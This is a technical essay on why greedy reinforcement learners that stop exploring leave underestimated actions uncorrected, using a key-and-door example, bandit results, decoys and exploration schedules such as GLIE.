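# Uncorrected value estimates for untried actions in reinforcement learners that stop exploring

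## How a reinforcement learner values actions, and what it means to value something as an end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores what has just happened. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with supervised learning, where a program studies examples that come with the correct answers. A reinforcement learner finds out its immediate reward and its new state, but not which action would have been best in the long run. To learn that, it has to try the alternatives.

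An agent gives up some reward when it tries alternatives, so designers usually reduce this exploration as training goes on. The agent may then be left with an estimate that is too low for an action it no longer takes (an untried action). Because it never takes the action, it gets no evidence against the estimate, which stays wrong (an uncorrected estimate). An onlooker may see the agent keep taking some intermediate step, such as fetching a key, long after the step has stopped helping, and conclude that the agent wants keys. It may, or it may only have a bad estimate of what would happen without one. To see why the two are hard to tell apart, one has to know what such an agent stores when it learns.

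### Rewards, values and the update

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s,a) giving the expected immediate reward for action a in state s, and a transition function T(s,a,s′) giving the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes reward over the long run.

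"The long run" usually means a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. One can read γ as an interest rate, the probability of surviving another step, or a device that keeps an infinite sum finite. The choice of γ can change which action is best. In one small environment that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, three opening moves are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5 at a discount of 0.9, so the second is best, but at a discount of 0.2 the first is best.

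The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted total the agent can expect from that state onward. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the discounted total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows some policy. Reward and value are easy to run together. Reward is what the environment pays at a single step, while value is a forecast of all the payments to come, and a step that pays nothing can have a high value because of where it leads. The best achievable values obey a recursion:

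Q\*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) max Q\*(s′,a′)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state, averaged over the possible next states.

An agent that knew R and T could calculate these numbers. Usually it knows neither, so it keeps a value estimate for each pair of state and action and revises the estimate from experience:

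Q(s,a) := Q(s,a) + α(target − Q(s,a))

The target is an estimate of the action's value based on the latest experience, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the way the current estimate moves towards it. If the current estimate is 0, the target is 9 and α is 0.1, the first update raises the estimate to 0.9, and a second update with the same target raises it to 1.71. When the agent keeps its estimates in a table, each update changes only the entry for the action it took.

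To compute the target, the agent can wait until the episode ends and add up the discounted rewards it received. This sum is the full return, and learning from it is called Monte Carlo updating. The agent can also look one step ahead and use r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where its own estimate for the next state replaces the later rewards. This is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn during an episode, which matters in tasks that have no natural end, but an error in one estimate then enters the targets for others.

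### Choosing actions, and what the estimates describe

A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest current value estimate. This is optimal once the estimates are right, but before then a few unlucky early samples can leave the best action "starved of data", as Kaelbling and colleagues put it. The common remedy is an ε-greedy policy, which picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise acts greedily. Designers often begin with a large ε and reduce it over training, following what is called an exploration schedule. The random picks are as likely to land on a hopeless action as on a promising one. Boltzmann exploration instead favors actions with higher estimates, choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where T here is a "temperature" that the designer lowers over time. An action with a low estimate therefore gets few trials, and fewer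 still as the temperature falls, whether or not the estimate is accurate.

The designer of an agent that sometimes acts at random must also choose which policy the agent's value estimates describe. On-policy methods estimate the value of the policy that generates the data, including its random moves, while off-policy methods use that data to estimate the value of a different policy. SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) is on-policy because its target, r + γQ(s′,a′), uses the action a′ that the agent takes next. Q-learning is off-policy because it replaces Q(s′,a′) with its maximum over a′, and so estimates the value of behaving optimally from the next step on, regardless of how the agent actually behaves.

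The teaching page *Temporal Difference Learning* describes a well-known exercise that shows the difference. An agent has to cross a grid twelve squares wide, from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. Each step gives a reward of -1, a fall gives -100 and sends the agent back to the start, and one move in ten is random. Q-learning settles on the shortest path, right along the cliff. SARSA settles on a longer path farther from it, because its estimates account for the chance of a random step over the edge. Neither agent has made an error, because they estimate the values of different policies. We can call a value estimate wrong only after specifying which policy it is supposed to describe.

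Q-learning's estimates provably converge to Q\* with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate decays suitably. Kaelbling and colleagues call the method "exploration insensitive" because how the agent explores does not affect what the estimates converge to, provided it tries every action in every state often enough. An agent that has stopped exploring no longer meets this condition.

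### Means and ends

Something has instrumental value for an agent if the agent wants it for what it leads to, and terminal value if the agent wants it for its own sake. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of a shopper who pockets the car keys in order to drive to the supermarket for chocolate. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. The shopper wanted the keys only as a means of getting the chocolate, so he takes them out of his pocket and orders in.

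The essay then builds a simple decision system in which the two sorts of value cannot mix. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a probability function gives the likelihood of each outcome for each action. An action's expected utility is the sum, over outcomes, of utility times probability. Suppose a sister has pneumonia, and the utility is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. If her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, those are also the expected utilities of the two actions. Her survival, the terminal value, is in the utility function. Penicillin is not, so its value comes entirely from the probabilities, which represent beliefs about what causes what, and would change if those beliefs changed. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as a convenient shortcut in the calculation, one to discard wherever the regularity behind it does not hold.

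Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy apply the distinction to reinforcement learning in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). In their account, the reward function expresses terminal goals, and instrumental goals appear as states with high value but little or no reward of their own. Their opening example has an AI assistant watching Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice doesn't show whether she likes vegetables better or dislikes them and is thinking of her health. The assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second. They discuss machines interpreting people, but a person interpreting a machine faces the same ambiguity.

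Here, the key has terminal value for an agent if the agent would still go for it when its estimates of every route were correct and the key no longer helped it reach the reward beyond. If the agent would stop going for the key once its estimates were correct, its persistence rests on a mistake. Some would object to applying the idea of terminal value to machines. *Terminal Value* (JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, 2014), a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, equates the terminal value of a general AI that has a reward function with maximising that function, and adds that the concept does not usefully apply to every AI. One could also argue that means and ends belong to plans, so a program that merely looks up numbers has neither. That seems a fair objection to loose talk of what a program "really wants", but the definition used here depends only on what the agent would do if its estimates were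 correct.

### A key, a door and two agents

Suppose an agent starts each episode in the same place and gets a reward of 10 on the last step, when it reaches a door. The discount factor is 0.9 per step. If the agent fetches a key first, the route takes five steps, so the reward is discounted four times and the route is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56. If it goes straight to the door, the route takes two steps and is worth 10 × 0.9, or 9.

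Early in training the door is locked, and the direct route earns 0. Later someone unlocks it permanently, but the agent can't tell at the start of an episode that this has happened. For simplicity, each route is a single choice, and the agent updates its estimate of that route's value from the full return. Errors therefore can't spread through bootstrapping, and there is no later choice on which SARSA and Q-learning could differ. The agent learns only two value estimates, one for each route.

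The key route is worse only because it is longer. Without discounting, both routes would be worth 10 once the door was open, and fetching the key would be harmless. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour reduces the discounted return by 2.44 per episode.

Suppose two agents both keep fetching the key after the door has been unlocked. Agent A gets reward only from the door. While the door was locked, it learned that the direct route gives no reward, and it still values that route at 0. Agent B correctly values the direct route at 9, but the key itself is also worth 4 to it, discounted to the start of the episode. Agent B therefore values the key route at 6.56 + 4 = 10.56.

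| | Key route | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted door reward, door locked | 6.56 | 0 |
| Discounted door reward, door unlocked | 6.56 | 9 |
| Agent A's estimate | 6.56 | 0 |
| Agent B's estimate | 10.56 | 9 |

Each agent is greedy with respect to its own value estimates, and each collects the key. If only the door's reward is counted, both fall short by 2.44. Judged by each agent's own standard, however, skipping the key would gain A 2.44 but lose B 1.56. B would lose because it has made no mistake about the world and prefers the detour.

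An agent like B could easily arise. Designers often reward an agent for intermediate steps to speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues show that reward functions learned from human choices can acquire the same bias toward intermediate steps, because people judge a situation partly by what they expect to follow from it. A person comparing clips of the agent during the locked period would favour those that end with the key in hand, and a standard method of reward learning could then assign reward to having the key itself.

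The consequences can be far worse than B's detour, after which it still goes on to the door. Marklund and colleagues construct an environment with three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental state with reward −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M. The agent must pass through the instrumental state to reach the goal, and afterwards it returns to the common state and stays there a long time. Suppose the learned reward function assigns M/20 to the instrumental state. When M is large and escapes from the common state are rare enough, the policy that maximises the learned reward stays in the instrumental state forever and receives a true average reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. They prove that even slight confusion of reward with value is enough to cause this in their small environment, and they leave a general theorem to later work.

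### What one number leaves out

A's table entry for the direct route is 0 and B's is 9, but the entries alone don't show what an agent values. An agent that values the door exactly as A does, but also has an aversion worth −9 to arriving without a key, would rate the direct route at 0 too, and its estimate would be correct. An agent that cares only about the door could rate the key route at roughly 10.56, as B does, if it learned its estimates when reaching the door with a key gave a reward of about 16. It would keep that estimate until further trips along the route brought the number down. In a toy problem, the designer can look up the reward function to see which explanation is right, but someone who has only the trained agent can't.

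Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, describe the Q-value as a bottleneck because it measures how good an action is without capturing how or why the agent arrived at that figure. They argue that nobody can recover that information afterwards. Their proof uses a chain of choices in which either first move can lead to a reward of 2. The starting state has a value of 2 whichever path the agent expects to follow, so one cannot infer the path from the value. The proof is slight and relies on a tie between two optimal policies, but the problem is more general because a Q-value is a sum, and many different lists of rewards add up to the same total.

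Neuroscientists' models of habit have the same feature. These models distinguish two kinds of control. Model-based control learns what each action leads to and calculates values from that knowledge as needed, while model-free control stores values and consults only those. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe the stored values as "divorced from the outcomes that they predict", so that only direct experience can change them. *Putting desire on a budget* (2012), a paper on dopamine and energy use, calls such values inscrutable because there is no way to examine how they were derived.

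Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, compare model-based and model-free learners in mazes modelled on Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. In one kind of test, the experimenter changes the reward at a place. In another, the experimenter changes which places connect, for instance by blocking a passage. A model-based learner that finds out about the change locally can immediately choose correctly from a distant starting point. A model-free learner generally cannot. Russek and colleagues stress that this is true however fast it learns, because it must first travel from the starting point to the altered place and experience the consequences.

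The shopper with the car keys has a belief about the chocolate that is separate from the desire for it, so a radio report can correct the belief, and the keys immediately lose their instrumental value. Agent A has no separate belief about the lock. A single 0 in its table combines what it once learned about the door with what the door is worth to it. Because no entry represents "the door is locked", news about the lock can't change anything in the table. Instrumental value is supposed to change with beliefs about facts, but in a learner of this kind it changes only with returns.

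An agent could also learn what Yau and colleagues call a "belief map" alongside its Q-values. The map is a tally of the states the agent expects to visit after each action, with later visits discounted. Multiplying it by the rewards of those states gives back the Q-value, and the match is exact in a table where both start from zero. In B's case, the map and the rewards together would show that 4 of the 10.56 came from the key. In A's case, the map for the direct route would show no payout at the door. Yau and colleagues try the method on blackjack, among other tasks, and compare a well-trained player with one trained on a small, fixed store of past hands. The second player stops drawing cards too early because it overestimates its chance of going bust. Its map shows this overestimate, whereas a Q-value alone would show only that it rated drawing a card poorly.

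Such records have to be made during training, and they help the person inspecting the agent more than the agent itself. The successor representation, a close relative of the belief map that Russek and colleagues study, also stores expected future visits separately from rewards. If the rewards change, the agent can recompute its values immediately, a property that *Reward Bases* (2024) derives by writing the values as a matrix of expected visits multiplied by a list of rewards. If the connections between states change, as they do when a door is unlocked, the stored visits are out of date. An agent A with this richer memory would still walk to the key, although an inspector could now see why.

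Most trained agents carry no such record, so an observer can only go by their behaviour. Both of these agents walk the same five steps and collect the same reward of 10 at the door. As long as each keeps choosing greedily from the estimates in the table, a thousand more episodes will look just like the first. What behaviour, if any, would distinguish them?

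## Why a greedy agent never corrects a low estimate

Agent A takes the key route because it rates that route at 6.56 and the direct route at 0. The trip returns 6.56, so the update changes nothing, and the agent learns nothing about the direct route. Because both estimates stay the same, the agent will fetch the key again in each of its next thousand episodes.

A greedy agent's estimates determine which action it takes, and the resulting data revise only the estimate for that action. Agent A correctly predicts the return from every trip it makes, so its prediction errors are all zero, just as a perfectly trained agent's would be. An engineer monitoring those errors would not detect the agent's one wrong prediction, because the agent never tests it.

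### Why the costly errors are underestimates

Suppose the agent had instead overrated the direct route, estimating it at 12 while the door was locked. It would walk to the door, get nothing and lower the estimate, repeating this until the estimate fell below 6.56. An agent corrects its overestimates by trying those actions, but it avoids the actions it underrates, so it gets no results that could raise their estimates.

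Whether the agent corrects an estimate depends on how that estimate ranks against the others. An agent that rated the open direct route at 7 would be 2 too low, but 7 is still higher than 6.56, so it would take the route, get 9 and correct the estimate. An agent that rated the locked direct route at 5 would be 5 too high and would never correct the error, but it would lose no reward, because the key route is better while the door is locked. The lasting errors that do reduce reward are all underestimates. Suppose the agent has settled on action a and has taken it often enough to value it correctly, but action b is better. Because the agent prefers a, its estimate for b is no higher than a's true value, which is lower than b's true value. The estimate for b must therefore be too low.

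Organisation researchers call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) starts from the observation that people and institutions often seem averse to risk and resistant to change. Denrell and March look for the explanation in how learners gather experience, rather than in traits such as a dislike of uncertainty, which observers usually cite. Agent A's behaviour might likewise be explained by how it gathered experience rather than by a desire for keys. The bias can appear even when the learner doesn't avoid an option completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that only sample an option less when they think it inferior.

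### Bad luck in a world that stays the same

Agent A's estimate was right until someone unlocked the door, but a greedy learner can also go wrong when nothing changes and the rewards aren't random. *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng et al., 2020) describes a single state with two actions, one that gives a reward of 0.1 and one that gives 1. Both estimates start at 0, so the agent picks its first action at random. That action's estimate then rises above 0, and the agent repeats the action forever. Half the time, this is the action that gives 0.1, and the agent gets a tenth of the reward it could have had.

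Most of the theory deals with noisy rewards in a setting called the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts and chooses one to pull in each round. Kaelbling and colleagues treat this as reinforcement learning with a single state. The choice between the key route and the direct route is a two-armed bandit as long as the lock doesn't change.

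Suppose one machine pays 1 with probability 0.9 and another pays 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise they pay nothing. The agent pulls each once, then always pulls the one with the higher average so far. With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, the better machine fails on its first pull and the worse one pays. The better machine's average is then 0, and the worse machine's average stays above 0 however often it later fails, so the agent never goes back to the better machine. The total probability of a permanent error is higher than 0.05. If both first pulls fail and the agent breaks ties at random, the worse machine may be the first to pay, which adds about 0.018. The better machine can also pay at first and then have a bad run.

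Theorists measure regret, the reward an agent loses by not choosing the best action from the start. Each pull of the worse machine loses 0.4 on average, so a 0.05 chance of permanent error means an expected loss of 0.02 per pull for as long as the game lasts. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of pulls is called linear, and theorists consider it a failure. Good bandit algorithms keep regret to roughly the logarithm of the number of pulls.

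Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give a similar example in which greedy choice gets stuck with probability 1/4. They trace the problem to the learner not seeing the rewards of actions it did not take. If it saw the reward of every action in every round, greedy choice would amount to ordinary fitting of a model to data.

*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that if an agent samples each arm a fixed number of times before it turns greedy, there is some bandit on which it has linear regret, however long this warm-up is. The proof relies on the best arm failing on every warm-up pull, which is very unlikely when the warm-up is long. With ten pulls and a success rate of 0.9, the probability is one in ten billion. If this were the only danger, a modest warm-up would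 be enough in practice.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models customers who choose between two products after reading all earlier reviews. If every customer picks the product with the better average rating, together they act as one greedy learner. Let N be the number of initial reviews of each product and Δ the difference in true quality. When Δ is smaller than about 1/√N, the probability that no customer ever picks the better product is at least a constant times 1/√N. Halving this bound takes four times as many initial reviews. When Δ is larger, the bound also contains a factor that shrinks exponentially in NΔ². A large number of initial reviews therefore protects a greedy learner well against large mistakes but much less well against small ones.

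The proof combines two events. The better arm's average at the end of the warm-up must be below some threshold, and the worse arm's average must never drop below a slightly higher one. A greedy learner can correct its error only if the worse arm's average falls low enough to make it switch back, and the second condition rules this out. The two events are independent because they concern different arms, so their probabilities multiply. Neither event is especially rare when the arms' mean rewards are close.

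Greedy choice can also fail when the learner reasons correctly from the evidence. Banihashem and colleagues consider a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability distribution over the arms' true averages and updates it by the rules of probability. Suppose this starting distribution is correct and gives expected payouts of 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2. The learner begins with arm 1 and tries arm 2 only if the evidence brings arm 1's expected advantage down to zero. Because the learner's beliefs are correct, that expected advantage, averaged over all possible outcomes, stays at 0.1. It is zero or less when the learner switches and can never exceed 1, so the learner never switches in at least a tenth of all cases. Some of those cases are permanent mistakes, as long as the starting distribution leaves enough room for arm 2 to be the better one.

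*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) surveys such results and reports that greedy choice among a fixed set of arms typically has a positive probability of failure. That probability may be small, but a learner that has made this error gets no further chance to correct its low estimate unless the arm it prefers performs worse than expected.

### What high starting values can and cannot do

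A long-standing remedy is to start every estimate so high that the agent drops an action only after it yields several low rewards. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the agent can still abandon the best action if its early rewards happen to be low, though the designer can make this risk as small as desired.

Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study a greedy learner that credits each machine with some imaginary pulls and successes. In the example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, suppose each machine gets three imaginary successes in three pulls. If the better machine then fails on its first real pull, its average is 3/4 instead of 0. The worse machine, having succeeded once, has an average of 4/4, but this drifts towards 0.5 as the agent keeps pulling. Once it drops below 3/4, the agent tries the better machine again. Zhou and colleagues show that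 the expected loss from permanent errors shrinks exponentially as the imaginary record grows. However, a larger record also makes the agent spend longer on poor machines before it gives them up. In the paper's simulations over limited numbers of rounds, well-tuned versions matched or beat leading algorithms that explore deliberately. A designer who knows that a run will be short may therefore reasonably accept a small chance of permanent error.

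Over longer runs, a fixed amount of optimism is not enough. Banihashem and colleagues let each customer add a margin to an average rating, and this margin shrinks as reviews accumulate. If the setting that controls the margin's size is fixed, some probability of permanent failure remains, however many customers follow. To reach the best possible regret, the setting has to grow with the total number of rounds.

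High starting values help against bad luck, but bad luck did not cause agent A's problem. Suppose its estimate for the direct route had started at 12, above the 9 it would receive if the door were open. With a learning rate of 0.1, each trip to the locked door would return 0 and reduce the estimate by 10%.

| Trips to the locked door | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
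| Estimate for the direct route | 12 | 10.80 | 9.72 | 8.75 | 7.87 | 7.09 | 6.38 |

After the sixth trip, the direct route's estimate is below 6.56, and the agent never takes that route again. When someone later unlocks the door, the estimate is 2.62 too low and stays there. Starting the key route's estimate at 12 as well would delay this but not prevent it. That estimate would fall towards 6.56 but never below it, so the agent would still make six trips to the locked door and then stop trying it.

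Raising the starting value delays the point at which the agent gives up, but not by much. Starting at 100, the agent would give up after 26 trips, and starting at 1,000, after 48. Each tenfold increase adds about 22 trips, and if the door stays locked through all of them, the result is the same. A single trip can decide the outcome. In the run that starts at 12, if someone had unlocked the door after the fifth trip, the sixth would have returned 9 and raised the estimate from 7.09 to 7.28. The key route had already settled at 6.56, so the agent would have kept going straight to the door.

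Rashid and colleagues instead base the optimism on a count, because a neural network soon loses the high values it starts with. They add a bonus C/(N+1)^M to each estimate, where N is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state and C and M are constants. An action keeps its full bonus until the agent takes it. But the bonus for the direct route would shrink with every trip to the locked door, and it would not grow back while the agent stayed away.

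An agent whose optimistic initial estimates no longer make it explore may still recover by accident. Suppose its estimate for the direct route is 6.38, and someone moves the key so that fetching it takes one more step. The key route now returns 5.90. After four trips, the agent's estimate for the key route drops below 6.38, so it goes back to the door and finds it open. Agent A, whose estimate for the direct route is 0, would switch only if the key route stopped giving any reward.

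### Decoys

In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) determine when greedy choice works for a broad class of problems. Their learner knows in advance a finite set of possible reward functions, one of which is true. Each function assigns an average reward to every arm. In each round, the learner finds the function that best fits its data so far and takes the arm with the highest average reward under that function.

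A greedy learner can get stuck on a decoy, which is a false reward function that ranks the wrong arm first but gives exactly the right average reward for that arm. For example, the reward function for a locked door becomes a decoy once someone unlocks the door, because it is still right about the key route and wrong only about the direct route.

A learner that accepts the decoy takes the key route and gets 6.56, which both the decoy and the true function predict. Its new data therefore fit both functions equally well, however many trips it makes.

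Slivkins and colleagues call a problem without decoys self-identifiable. In such a problem, an agent that knows the set of possible reward functions can tell that an arm is inferior once it learns that arm's exact average reward. Suppose the agent knew that the two routes' values add up to 15.56. After a return of 6.56 from the key route, it could infer that the direct route is worth 9, and it would switch to the direct route without having tried it.

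The main theorem shows that self-identifiability determines whether the greedy learner succeeds. If the problem is self-identifiable, the learner's expected regret grows only logarithmically with time, whatever data it starts from. If there is a decoy and the learner starts with one sample of each arm, it has a positive probability of taking the decoy's arm in every later round, so its expected regret is linear. The proof of failure again needs two coincidences: the initial samples of the other arms resemble the decoy's values, and the average for the decoy's arm stays close to its true value from then on. The lower bound on this probability can be extremely small, since it falls exponentially with the number of arms and rises only when the decoy is easy to distinguish from the other candidates. The theorem therefore shows that permanent error is possible, but gives little information about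 how common it is.

Greedy choice succeeds in some problems because their structure lets the learner find out about one action by taking another. Slivkins and colleagues show that in a self-identifiable problem, any algorithm, greedy or not, succeeds if it avoids actions it has already identified as inferior.

Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, study arms whose average rewards all depend linearly on one unknown number. Every pull gives information about that number, and the greedy learner settles on the best arm with probability 1. But if one arm's reward does not depend on the unknown number, the learner can settle permanently on the wrong arm, because pulling that arm leaves its beliefs unchanged and so it pulls the arm again. The key route likewise gives the agent no information about the lock, because it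 returns 6.56 whether or not the door is locked.

Mersereau and colleagues prove that a low estimate can go uncorrected even under a policy that maximises expected discounted reward. Exploring gives up reward now for a benefit that comes later and counts for less, so at some point the best plan is to stop exploring. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) makes a related point about choosing between an arm with a fixed, known reward and one with an unknown reward. Any rule that depends only on the learner's current beliefs will stay with the known arm forever once it has chosen it. An uncorrected estimate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was badly designed.

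Variety in the agent's circumstances can also substitute for exploration. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a description of the current situation before each choice. If rewards depend linearly on the features in that description and the situations are varied enough, Slivkins and colleagues find no decoys. Different situations make different arms look best, and what the learner finds out in one situation applies to the others. Episodes in which the key was missing would provide this variety for agent A, if it applied what it learned about the door in those episodes to the others. Without such variety, Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost every instance of the standard bandit structures they examine, including those with linear and polynomial rewards.

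All these results concern single choices. In *When Can Pure Exploitation Succeed in Linear RL?*, Saravanan and Salla (2026) extend the idea to tasks with several steps. Here a decoy is an alternative environment in which the agent's current policy is optimal and produces the same sequences of states, actions and rewards, with the same probabilities, as in the real environment. As long as the agent keeps following that policy, its data can't rule out that the policy is already optimal. Saravanan and Salla construct a task with two steps and two actions in which a greedy learner loses at least half a point of reward in every episode. They also show that when there are no decoys, the greedy learner's average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Both proofs assume value estimates that are linear in known features, and the second needs some further technical assumptions.

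An observer who has only agent A's logs can't tell whether A is making a mistake any more than A can. After A settles on the key route, its logs would look the same whether the door was locked or open. The observer would need information about the door that A's behaviour never reveals.

### Untried, unvisited and out of date

An agent can lack evidence about an alternative for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

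A greedy agent may have visited a state many times without ever taking one of the actions available there. In the example from Rashid and colleagues, the agent faces the same choice at every step and has never taken the other action. In a table, the estimate for an untried action is still the initial value the designer chose. A single trial would begin to correct it, and the agent could try the action each time it returns to the state. High initial values and count bonuses work well in this case.

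A state that the agent has never visited is harder to learn about. Suppose there were a second room behind the door, with a larger reward in it. To find out, the agent would have to make a series of moves, some of which might look poor at the time, and one random action would seldom be enough. In an agent that bootstraps, estimates for the unvisited room also affect choices made much earlier, because they enter the targets for the actions that lead towards it. Rashid and colleagues therefore use their bonus both when the agent chooses an action and when it computes a target. Including the bonus in the target leads the agent back to places where it still has actions to try. If a tester put the agent in the second room and it turned round to fetch a key, this would be little evidence of what it had learned from experience, since it had never been in that room.

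Agent A's case is different again because it did try the direct route, and its evidence was accurate until someone unlocked the door. Methods that judge uncertainty by counting trials fail here. An agent that had found the door locked two hundred times would rate the direct route at 0 with high confidence, and more early exploration would only have increased that confidence.

The bandit theorems assume that average rewards stay fixed, so they don't cover the door being unlocked. Once the door is open, agent A is in the same position as a learner caught on a decoy. This doesn't require bad luck, since any greedy agent that had learned the truth about the locked door would end up the same way. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that many exploration techniques aim for a state in which the agent rarely or never explores, which is appropriate only if the environment doesn't change. If it may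 change, the agent has to keep exploring to notice any changes.

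## How long exploration must last to correct an estimate

Agent A would have to go straight to the open door 13 times before its estimate for that route exceeded the key route's 6.56. Each trip returns 9, so with a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0, the estimate after n trips is 9 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is 6.46 after 12 trips and 6.71 after 13. Until then, the agent takes the direct route only when it explores. Afterward, the direct route is the greedy choice, and ordinary experience raises the estimate toward 9.

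### Conditions for convergence

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof also requires bounded rewards and a table with a separate estimate for each state and action. The learning rates on successive trials of an action must add up to infinity, so that an estimate can recover from any initial error, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that random variation in the returns averages out. A learning rate of 1/n on the nth trial satisfies both requirements. A constant rate of 0.1 satisfies only the first, so the estimates keep fluctuating when rewards are noisy.

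Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that requiring infinitely many trials may seem a strong condition, but they say that when rewards and transitions are random, no method could guarantee finding an optimal policy under a weaker one.

Watkins and Dayan also prove that the agent's current estimates are exactly the optimal values of a game played with a stack of cards. Each card records one of the agent's experiences (the state, the action, the reward and the next state). The stack runs from the newest experience on top to a bottom card that holds the agent's initial estimates. To take an action, a player goes down the stack to the first card for that state and action, then tosses a biased coin whose chance of heads is the learning rate the agent used on that occasion. On heads, the player receives the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there and continues with only the older cards.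 On tails, the player looks further down for another matching card. As the agent adds more cards for every action, the game comes to resemble the real environment.

Agent A's value of 0 is right for the cards it holds, because every card for the direct route records a locked door. If the agent adds 13 cards from the open door, the coin comes up heads on at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 0.746. Multiplying this by 9 gives 6.71, the figure above.

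Q-learning can meet these conditions even if the agent behaves randomly forever. The estimates of an on-policy learner such as SARSA include the reward it loses by exploring, so they approach the optimal values only if its exploration rate falls to zero. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) describes a class of exploration schedules called GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". Under such a schedule, the agent takes every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and its policy becomes greedy in the limit. With a GLIE schedule, a table of values and suitable learning rates, SARSA converges to the optimal values and to an optimal policy.

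An agent whose exploration rate falls toward zero will still try an action infinitely often, with probability 1, if the probabilities of taking that action on successive visits to a state add up to infinity. Singh and colleagues show that ε = c/n on the nth visit, with c between 0 and 1, falls slowly enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A rate of 1/n² falls too fast, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the agent makes only a finite number of exploratory moves in that state even in an endless run.

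Here n counts visits to the particular state. Suppose an agent sets ε to 1 divided by the episode number and reaches some room only in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its exploration rates in that room add up to only 2, so it stops exploring there after a handful of exploratory moves, even though it keeps returning forever. The same schedule would be adequate in a room it entered every episode.

### The wait in the key-and-door example

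An ε-greedy agent with two routes takes the lower-rated one with probability ε/2, because half of its random picks choose the higher-rated one. Suppose someone unlocks the door at episode 1,000, when the agent's estimate for the direct route is 0.

| Exploration after episode 1,000 | Chance of a direct trip in the next episode | Further episodes until the expected number of trips reaches 13 |
|---|---|---|
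| ε = 0.1 | 5% | 260 |
| ε = 0.01 | 0.5% | 2,600 |
| ε = 1/t | 0.05%, then falling | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| ε = 1/t² | 0.00005%, then falling | never |
| ε = 0 | 0 | never |

When ε = 1/t, where t is the episode number, the expected number of direct trips between episode 1,000 and episode T is about ½ ln(T/1,000). The agent has an even chance of making the first of these trips by about episode 4,000, but each additional expected trip multiplies T by about 7.4. It has an even chance of completing the thirteenth by about episode 10¹⁴, which would take more than 3,000 years at a thousand episodes a second. Very long waits are common enough to make the average wait infinite.

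This schedule still meets both GLIE conditions. The theorem assumes an environment that doesn't change, but one can treat the unlocking as the start of a new environment, with the agent's current estimates as the initial ones. The agent will correct its error with probability 1, but the theorem gives no useful bound on how long that will take.

Small changes to such a schedule can greatly change the number of episodes needed. Singh and colleagues also describe a GLIE form of Boltzmann exploration, in which the temperature depends on the gap between the estimates. With two actions, this method chooses the lower-rated one with a probability of about 1/n, twice that of the ε-greedy schedule. The expected number of trips then reaches 13 after about 440 million episodes instead of 200 trillion.

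With ε = 1/t², the expected number of further direct trips over the rest of the run is about 0.0005. The agent therefore has about a 0.05% chance of making another trip, and one trip would only raise its estimate to 0.9.

Under Boltzmann exploration at a fixed temperature, the probability of a trip depends on how wrong the estimate is. At a temperature of 1, agent A would wait about 700 episodes on average for its first direct trip. That trip narrows the gap between the routes' estimated values, so the second wait averages about 290 episodes and the third about 130. All 13 trips take about 1,275 episodes in total. At a temperature of 0.5, the first wait alone averages about 500,000 episodes. Lowering the temperature therefore stops the correction of the worst underestimates first.

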